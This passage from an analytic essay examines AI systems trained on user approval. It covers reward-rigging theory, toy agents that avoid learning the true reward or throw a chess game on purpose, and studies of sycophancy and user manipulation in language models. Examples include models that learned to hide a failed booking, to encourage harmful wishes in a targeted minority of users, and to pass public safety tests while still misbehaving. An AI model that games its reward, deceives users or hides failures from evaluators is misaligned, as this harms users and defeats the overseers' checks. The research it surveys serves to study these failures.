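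They prove that an unriggable process never leads the best policy to sacrifice reward with certainty. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy do so. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another but preserves mixtures, so an even mix of two functions becomes an even mix of their replacements.

The main idea of the proof fits in a small table. If a process is riggable, there is a point at which two actions lead, on average, to different reward functions. Call these functions F and G, and suppose action 1 leads to F and action 2 leads to G. The relabelling can give them these payoffs:

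| | Payoff under F | Payoff under G |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 0 |

Action 2 scores one point more than action 1 under either function. But an agent that takes action 1 learns F and scores 1, while an agent that takes action 2 learns G and scores 0, so the highest-scoring policy takes action 1.

The theorem rules out a riggable process that is safe for all possible payoffs, but not every riggable system will sacrifice reward. When asking the mother carries no penalty, the process is just as riggable, yet the child loses nothing.

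### The agent that avoids asking

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid. Money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. A banker gets a reward of 10 for reaching the money, a doctor gets 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and every turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent adopts the career named by the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, it treats the two careers as equally likely to be right.

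The researchers took the mother's answer as the correct one. They compared the ordinary agent with another that treats her answer as correct whether or not it asks, an example of the counterfactual repair that they propose. They trained both by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each setup:

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Score it records | True score | Comparison agent |
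|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows the answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Agree, with either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows the answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent already has enough information to predict the mother's answer, so it learns nothing from hearing it. It still walks over to her, losing 0.4 points on the detour, because the banker's function counts in full only if the agent hears her answer.

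The second row is more worrying. The agent could predict that either parent would say "doctor", but as long as it doesn't ask, half the weight stays on banker, and going for the money scores ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the correct function, it has earned nothing and lost 0.1 for the turn. Someone comparing the recorded scores would prefer this agent, at 4.9, to the one that went for the stethoscope, at 0.9. Asking a parent would reveal the failure, but it would also lower the agent's score.

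This result depends on the probability the designers assign to "banker" when nobody has answered, but that probability can be small. If it is one in ten, taking the money scores 10 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 for going straight for the stethoscope and 0.7 for asking the father first.

### Losing at chess on purpose

Making a process unriggable only stops the agent from shifting the average reward function. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the coin lands, the agent may choose to swap the two reward functions but not the sides. It would then play white and be rewarded for a black win, or the reverse.

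The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But deliberately losing a game is much easier than winning one, so the agent swaps the functions and plays to lose. The learning process then always gives the opposite of the answer the designers intended.

The third row of the grid table has the same weakness. When all four combinations are equally likely, each parent has an even chance of saying "banker", so the choice of parent doesn't change the average. The agent asks the father because he is nearer, and when the parents disagree it pursues the wrong career. Similarly, if an operator of the reading app checked only that half the users still preferred science and half politics, they could miss that the app had swapped the two halves.

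Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same average behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. But the uninfluenceable process can involve strange reward functions. For these parents, when both would say "banker", it uses one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's, which neither parent recommended.

Uninfluenceable learning processes avoid these problems, but developers have to specify a great deal in advance. The researchers write that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Yet developers usually want users to be able to correct a system after it has started.

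### The argument, premise by premise

The case for calling an approval-based objective unfalsifiable has three premises:

1. The system can move its users' standards far enough that they approve of whatever it keeps providing.
2. Only the moved standard supplies the verdict.
3. Nobody measures how far the standard has moved.

If all three premises are true, no sustained result will show up as a failure. Many systems won't meet the first premise, but a weaker version requires only that the system can move standards to some extent. Together with the other two premises, this version supports the weaker conclusion that a rise in approval doesn't establish better service. The rise in approval from 60% to 80% requires only the weaker version.

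### Preferences that resist

Repeated exposure hardly changes some tastes, and it can make people like something less. If approval of tax law articles levelled off at 40% after three months, the strong version of the first premise would be false, and the operator would have an example of failure.

The app would have no reason to produce that example, however, because it would do better with tastes that are easier to create. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, a system has an incentive to influence people towards a particular standard if that standard is the most likely one at the end under every optimal policy, but not under inaction. People's resistance to tax law doesn't remove the app's incentive to influence them towards celebrity stories. The objective has moved from the strictest grade to the middle one, where failure would show only under actions the system avoids. That is an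 improvement for an operator who is willing to override the app.

If resistance were complete, the setting would be reward-uninfluenceable and the argument would fail. As long as the same users answered honestly, any rise in approval beyond what the baseline would have produced would have to come from better service. Most people are probably between these extremes, and they may be easier to influence on a subject they have never thought about than on one they have cared about for years.

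### Regret

Another objection is that people notice what has happened to them. A user might look back on a year of reading celebrity stories and wish they had spent it differently. This regret shows that part of their earlier standard has survived, so the second premise is not quite true.

But the nightly question covers only the day's articles. Someone can enjoy tonight's articles, truthfully say yes, and still regret having acquired a taste for them. That regret affects the recorded answers only if it spoils the evening's enjoyment or the operator asks about it. Some preference changes also remove the regret. Alice ended up satisfied after her assistant soothed her worries about her diet, and Bob approved of the conspiracy feed after it converted him.

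Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, observe that many users of existing platforms seem to regret the time they spend there. They also cite experiments in which people induced to stay off social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. This is evidence against the strictest grade for those platforms, since a platform that had fully reshaped its users' standards would leave them little to regret. The mildest grade could still apply, because engagement figures can rise even when users regret their time.

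### Facts from outside

Users of a system may leave, fall ill, lose money or fail exams, and some of these outcomes don't depend on whether anyone approves of the system.

Kleinberg and colleagues model users who quit. They compare a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, although the guest who emptied it may have hoped to be kept from eating more. In their model, each user has an impulsive side, which continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective side, which wants a limited number of items and decides whether to visit at all. The researchers treat the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones.

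Suppose it wants 10 items on average, each worth 1.2, while the time each takes would be worth 1 elsewhere. Without the impulsive side, a visit has a net value of 10 × 0.2 = 2. If each item has a probability p of triggering the impulse to continue, the user sees an average of p / (1 − p) further items after having had enough, each at a cost of 1. The net value is then

2 − p / (1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the average session is 11 items long and worth 1 to the user. At p = 0.6 it is 11.5 items long and worth 0.5. At p = 0.7 it would be 12.3 items long and worth −0.3, so the user stops coming. The platform sees engagement rise with each increase in p until the user abruptly quits. A platform could also get sessions of 11.5 items by offering enough good material that the user's reflective side wanted that many, and those sessions would be worth 2.3. Session length doesn't distinguish these sessions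 from the ones worth 0.5, even in a randomized test.

Quitting reveals the failure here only because the reflective side has fixed preferences and correctly predicts how a visit will go. If the platform also gradually raised how much the reflective side valued each item, the user might never quit.

People also interpret outside facts through the standards they have at the time. Boudry recounts a study in which the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues observed a doomsday cult. When the world failed to end, members who had given up their jobs and belongings became more committed, while those who had kept their belongings and waited at home were more likely to drop the belief. Most users of a reading app have given up very little for it, so a plain fact would probably affect them more than it affected the committed believers.

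An outside fact also has to count in the evaluation. If the operator reports only the share of users who say yes, for example, users who leave don't count.

### Measuring the movement

The third premise is about what operators do, so it is the easiest to make false. An operator could ask people what they want before they use the system, ask them again later, and compare both answers with those of people who never used it. Approval-based objectives don't prevent this, and an objective that is unfalsifiable today may become falsifiable once someone collects the data.

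Collecting more data from users the system has already influenced gives a more precise estimate of what they want now, but it can't show what they would have wanted without that influence. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) argues that some biases from fitting AI to observed human behaviour don't shrink as the sample grows, and that observation alone can't remove them. The paper is mainly concerned with unrepresentative samples and human-centred goals, but its argument also applies to preferences the system has influenced.

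As a motivating example, the same paper cites a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which people's preferences during conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey. Influence would produce such a gap, but the gap could also arise without it, because people may answer differently when asked in the abstract what they want from a chatbot than when they see a particular reply. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to repeat the survey after the conversations and include a control group that had no conversations.

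## Language models trained on their users' approval

Ratings alone do not show whether people approve of answers that serve them badly, so researchers also have to judge the answers by another measure, such as whether they are true. Several studies of language models allow this comparison. In some, users' standards stay the same but their ratings are a poor guide to quality. In others, users' beliefs may have shifted by the time they rate the answer.

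### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot partly on the hearts its users left, compared three versions on live traffic. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Users left 9.7% more hearts at a weight of 0.1 than at 0, and 28% more at 0.3. The helpfulness score fell slightly at 0.1 and more at 0.3, and both versions lost some safety. Those two scores came from models fitted to trained annotators' judgements, so the responses got worse by the annotators' standard as users left more hearts.

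Part of the gain in hearts came from warmer goodbyes more than from better service. Users often leave a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation, and the reward model learned to associate hearts with goodbyes. When hearts were given too much weight, the chatbot began closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" and its tone became bubblier. The reward model also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because users seldom react warmly to them. All this could have happened without any change in users' preferences, since they presumably already liked warm goodbyes.

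A 28% rise in hearts means only about 128 per 100,000 responses instead of 100, but everyone who used that version got the new tone.

Another Meta project relied less on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' rankings, because data on users' reactions stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. Predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting served only to select training examples.

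But the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the researchers judged each new version by how much it raised engagement among real users over seven days. Seven of the eight versions tested raised it, by up to 19.4% on a measure of depth. Users' behaviour therefore still determined what counted as an improvement, and a week is little time to notice a version slowly changing what its users want from a conversation.

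### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update included a new reward signal from users' ratings, changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Because this assessment covers the combined changes, it doesn't establish how sycophantic the model would have been without the ratings.

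User approval also helped the update pass its final review. OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. Like Meta with its video survey, OpenAI had used one kind of signal both to train the system and to check the result.

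Within two days of the full release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, partly from the feedback of a much larger group of users. The objective was therefore not strictly unfalsifiable, because the failure did show up in the evaluation. But those users had spent only a few days with the new model, so the episode can't show how they would have reacted to one that gradually became more flattering over a year.

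According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should discourage flattery that users soon tire of but, as with any longer horizon, it could also reward influence that takes longer to work.

### Training on simulated users

Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its experience doesn't show how much training on ratings contributed. A simulation can isolate that effect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from 2024. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, whose replies and ratings came from other language models. The researchers then trained it on the conversations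 with especially good or bad ratings and used the updated model in the next round. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up data without comparing pairs of replies.

They built four settings in which a harmful reply could earn a better rating:

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
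| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a harmful action | The user going ahead, which led to a good experience in the short term | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | Agree even with extreme views |

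The model had mostly behaved well before this training, but harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme. Its replies varied at random, and training reinforced the ones that got better ratings, so it developed these tactics without anyone instructing it to try them. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one more than three times as large, changed in the same way.

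At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. That is plausible for the booking task, where users can't see that the tool has failed, but not for therapy-style conversations, where many people would value a difficult truth. The researchers therefore reran the therapy setting with most users preferring sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

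Suppose that 2 users in 100 approve only of encouragement and the other 98 approve only of sound advice. A model that encourages everyone pleases 2 users, one that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98, and one that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of pleases all 100. Training on approval would therefore favor the third model, although its average rating is only two points higher than the second's. An operator who read 50 of its conversations at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no harmful ones.

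A model has less opportunity to exploit the weaknesses of individual raters when they are paid annotators rather than users. It usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its response, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share.

### Safety training, filters and tests

One of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. In some runs these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

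The other remedy used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the trained model from learning to falsely claim success, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the filter was more likely to let through. In therapy-style talk and political questions, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

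Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the trained model and the original, even without the added safety examples. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the two models scored about the same. The trained model behaved badly only with certain people in certain kinds of conversation, which the tests didn't include. To find the problem, someone would have to check conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually can't do.

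The researchers also asked a trained model to reason in writing before it replied. It almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being, and sometimes misread the user's situation to do so. This written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence of intent. But it suggests that an operator who relied on the model's explanations would get reassuring ones.

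No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers designed the ratings to reward harm. The results show that a model can learn whatever behavior evaluators reward, even when only a small minority reward it, but they can't show how many real users would reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues answer that a small minority is enough for a model to learn the behavior. They also point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding answers. The simulated conversations were also short, and training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than training over one or two. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about influence that raises ratings only after a long time.

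### How real people rate agreeable models

Two sets of experiments with real people supply some of the evidence the simulation lacks. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied advice about personal conflicts, drawing partly on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. On 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, eleven language models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

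In one experiment, 804 people read about such a conflict and then saw an AI reply that either endorsed the narrator's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

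For the conflicts taken from Reddit, the forum's verdict is an independent but imperfect standard, and people rated the reply that contradicted it higher. The conversations about participants' own conflicts had no such standard. Some of those participants may have been in the right, in which case the agreeable model gave them the better answer.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three had written instructions to adopt a persona, which was objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no such instructions and showed the model's ordinary behaviour. All four scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test, but they differed widely in how they responded when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as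 a four-day working week, with one of the four versions.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Clears both sides of the same conflict | Respect, against objective | Satisfaction, against objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

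The last two columns show how much higher people rated each version than the objective persona, on five-point scales. People rated the objective persona significantly lower than every other version on both scales. The sycophantic personas were rated no higher than the default, which already sided with the user in 72% to 80% of cases on three tests where a neutral model would do so half the time.

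This fits the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who had checked that their sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. Both studies suggest that people prefer the usual level of agreeableness to something more candid. Naveed and Fain's results also suggest that the preference may level off at that point. If so, training on ratings would give a developer little reason either to make the default more sycophantic or to avoid doing so, since ratings stayed about the same between versions whose accuracy under pressure was 59.6% and 8.7%.

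With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy on separate questions, so no participant chose a false answer over a true one. Their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the objective persona's manner. If so, a warmer version that was just as accurate could close the gap.

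An agreeable model doesn't always do a worse job, either. In a second study, 198 people wrote two short emails and revised them using feedback from one of the four versions. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the versions in final quality, as graded by another language model.

### Thumbs-up ratings of Claude

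Experiments can't show how often such problems come up in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead a user to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Claude models graded each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, over 95% of the grades were within one level of a person's, which is a fairly loose match on such a short scale.

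Anthropic estimates that Claude had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, their value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and their actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild potential was more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion.

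To see what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample, consisting of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the sample overall, and the pattern was consistent across subject areas.

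People choose whether to leave a rating, so these users may not be typical, and no one knows how they would have rated a different reply. Someone who wants reassurance and gets it may also leave happier than someone who wants a broken program fixed, regardless of how good the help was. Still, disempowerment potential didn't put these users off enough to pull their ratings below average.

The share of thumbs-up ratings also rose, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Over the same period, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose too. Better models could explain the higher ratings, and changes in who gives feedback could have affected both figures. As with the reading app's rise from 60% to 80%, the thumbs-up rate alone can't show how much of the increase came from better service.

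To examine whether training would exploit users' ratings, Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is a reward model fitted to comparisons between replies. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger sets. If it favoured disempowering replies, they should have become more common among its picks as the sets grew.

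The share of disempowering replies neither rose substantially nor fell. The preference model didn't appear to show the tendency found in users' raw ratings, but it didn't reliably protect against such replies. This result comes from one preference model tested on artificial conversations, and preference models are only part of how developers now train their models. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it hasn't disappeared.

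Some of the replies that counted as disempowering are also hard to object to. In one example, a tired user who hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the AI to "just decide for me". Both replies say to eat first, but one gives a firm plan and the other ends by asking the user what sounds more doable. The grader counted the firm plan as disempowering. The preference model scored it higher, and many people would probably agree with that ranking.

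### Ratings from people whose beliefs have moved

In most of these cases, approval can stop matching quality without any lasting change in what users want. People liked warm goodbyes and agreement before the model supplied them. The simulated traveller who gives a thumbs-up for a booking that doesn't exist falsely believes it was made, and would give a thumbs-down on learning the truth. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a user's changed behaviour affected later ratings only in the setting about harmful actions. The researchers built in that link themselves and call the setup unrealistic.

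Cheng and colleagues have better evidence that the standard itself can change. People who discussed their own conflicts with the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who used the other model. They were also about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger, 62% for being in the right and 28% for repair, among people who only read about a conflict and answered as if they were the narrator. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be one reason for these effects.

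People judge advice about a quarrel partly by who they think was right, so someone who has become surer of being right may well give a lower rating to the next reply that suggests apologizing. But the experiments compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one and had no control group without a conversation. Some of the difference may therefore have come from the non-sycophantic model persuading people that they were wrong. The results also do not show that the change in belief caused the higher ratings, since people may simply have enjoyed the agreement.

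Naveed and Fain asked for participants' opinions before and after each discussion. People changed their answer in roughly 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the four versions. They lost confidence most often with the objective persona, the version they liked least. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with that persona and 3.6% of those with the default, although the evidence for an overall difference between versions was borderline after correction for multiple tests. Becoming less sure can be an improvement, but the researchers had no correct answers to contested policy questions against which to check whether it was.

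Sharma and colleagues found the closest real-world parallel to users approving of a model by standards it has changed. In 0.048% of the December conversations, users showed signs of having taken on a false belief, for instance by saying that Claude had opened their eyes. Rated conversations with such signs received more thumbs-up than average, and most of the users whose beliefs had changed expressed no regret. When users had instead acted against their values, for instance by sending a message Claude drafted, ratings were well below average. The researchers often identified such actions by the user's regret, which partly explains the contrast.

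Even here, the transcripts don't show what the users would have believed without Claude. Many arrived with a theory, asked Claude to confirm it, and built on the answer. Users who were already convinced would also have approved of hearing that they were right. To distinguish them from users Claude had convinced, researchers would need to know what both groups believed beforehand.

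## How far systems change what people want

Randomized experiments avoid this difficulty because the groups start with the same beliefs on average. Experimenters have run them on displayed ratings, social media feeds and chatbots. Most of these experiments measured what people said or believed within minutes or weeks, and few checked what people still wanted months later.

### Predicted ratings that pull real ones towards them

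MovieLens, a film site built by researchers at the University of Minnesota, predicts how many stars a user will give each film. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues tested whether displaying the prediction affects the rating. They asked users to re-rate films and showed some of them "predictions" one point above or below their earlier rating. Users re-rate films fairly consistently, repeating about 60% of their ratings, according to Sami's lecture slides *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009). But those shown an altered prediction tended to move towards it, and some even switched from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, as Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* describes. Altered predictions also shifted ratings of films that users hadn't rated before. Users noticed when predictions were inaccurate and were less satisfied with them.

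The users who re-rated films were partly relying on memory. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) instead had people rate something they had just seen. In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most of them also saw a recommender's supposed prediction of their rating, which the researchers had set to either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5.

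| When people saw the number | Average rating after 4.5 | Average rating after 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 |
| Before, from a system "in its early stages" | 3.08 | 2.83 |

People who saw no number gave the episode 3.22. The gap in the first row was 0.71 standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings vary from person to person. The gap in the last row was not statistically significant. People therefore seem to discount a prediction from a system they have little reason to trust.

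In the second experiment, a real recommender predicted a rating for each of 197 people, and the researchers showed the prediction unchanged, raised it by 1.5 points, lowered it by 1.5 points, or left it out. Ratings were 0.52 points higher on average with the raised prediction than with the lowered one, a gap of 0.53 standard deviations. Showing the accurate prediction had no effect compared with showing none. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes shown with predictions that had been altered by various amounts. On average, their ratings moved 0.35 points in the same direction for each point of alteration, though a few people's ratings moved in the opposite direction.

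When a displayed prediction pulls a user's rating toward it, the recommender looks more accurate than it is. Suppose a user would have given a joke 3 stars and the system predicts 4, an error of one star. If seeing the prediction raises the rating to 3.35, the recorded error is only 0.65 stars, and about a third of the error is missing from the operator's data.

The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), presents the results as evidence that viewers' preference ratings are malleable. The experiments support that claim about ratings, but they are weaker evidence that people's tastes changed. The predicted rating had about the same effect when people saw it after the episode, too late to change how much they enjoyed watching, so it probably affected how they turned their experience into a score. Bockstedt's later work also suggests this. According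 to Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game*, people leaned less towards a prediction on a scale from "hate it" to "love it" than towards one given as a number.

### OkCupid's false matches

A displayed number can also change what people do. The dating site OkCupid gives each pair of users a match percentage, which by its own measures was good at predicting which pairs would keep talking. Rudder (2014) explained in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* that the company wondered whether the percentage worked only because users believed it. To test this, OkCupid told pairs with a 30% match that their match was 90%. It also told some good matches they were bad ones.

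OkCupid counted an exchange of four messages as a conversation. For pairs with a true match of 30%, a first message led to a conversation 10% of the time when the site displayed the true figure and 17% of the time when it displayed 90%. For pairs with a true match of 90%, the rate was 20% when the site displayed the true figure and 16% when it told them they were a bad match. Bad matches who were told they were good were therefore about as likely to have a conversation as good matches who were told they were bad.

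Rudder concluded that the suggestion alone makes people like each other. One user, Jennifer, objected in the comments that four messages may only show that people trust the site enough to give someone a chance. She had spent two hours on dates with 90% matches who bored her, hoping things would improve, and suggested asking people what they thought of each other a few weeks later. OkCupid told the pairs their correct percentages after the test, but the post doesn't report how many were still in touch. The test shows that displaying the match percentage helped produce the company's usual evidence for its formula, but not that anyone's taste in partners changed.

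### Feeds on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

Feeds seldom display a predicted rating, so they would have to influence people mainly through what they show. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. But their positions on issues, feelings about the other party and political knowledge did not differ significantly from those of users who kept the ranked feed.

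Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept Facebook's feed ranking but reduced by about a third how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. The experiment involved 23,377 users and lasted about three months. None of its eight attitude measures, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims, changed detectably.

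In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and offered real YouTube videos. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they varied whether the recommendations were balanced or slanted towards one side of a policy debate. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on policy attitudes. However, exposure was brief, and the researchers note that academic experiments cannot reliably detect very small effects.

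These results count against the idea that feeds quickly and substantially change people's politics. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of use, because most participants in the Meta experiments had long been using the ranked feed, so it had already had time to influence both groups. The comparison group's feed was also unusual, because Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the time of the election.

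### Feeds on X

Two experiments on X found changes in attitudes. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down their feeds. Seeing fewer such posts made people warmer towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount.

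Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to the ranked feed or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement and made some opinions more conservative, including views on policy priorities and the war in Ukraine. Switching from the ranked feed to the newest-first one had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

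According to the researchers, this asymmetry arose because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off. The newest-first feed then continued to show them those accounts. This may partly explain the null results at Meta, since removing a ranking doesn't undo the choices people made while they had it. Influence can also last without a deep change in the person, because the accounts they follow can keep exposing them to the same views, whether or not they would choose those accounts again.

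All these studies were mainly about politics, while the reading app's score depends more on whether its users enjoy celebrity stories or science. Following an account is indirect evidence that someone likes its posts.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Unlike a feed, which can only select from what others have made, a chatbot can respond to a person's particular objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

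The AI models moved agreement by about 14 points more than the control conversation. Their effect was 8.2 points larger than that of ordinary people, 5.9 points larger than that of professional canvassers, and 4.6 points larger than that of elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and stood to win up to £1,000. Further coaching, including practice against the AI, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

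The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. A typical AI message was 294 words long and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. An AI held to human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, how far people moved correlated closely with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and less closely with the number of accurate claims. People were poor at noticing which claims were false. So these are changes in belief, and some of them rest on false information, so a correction might undo them.

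The effect extended to donations. People given a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to Save the Children gave 21.3 pence more after talking to an AI than after an unrelated chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence.

### One open conversation and eight covert weeks

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a topic the researchers picked, which users of an ordinary assistant seldom do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid people to use it regularly. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to one of three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's own position on universal basic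 income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| | Eight covert weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
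| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

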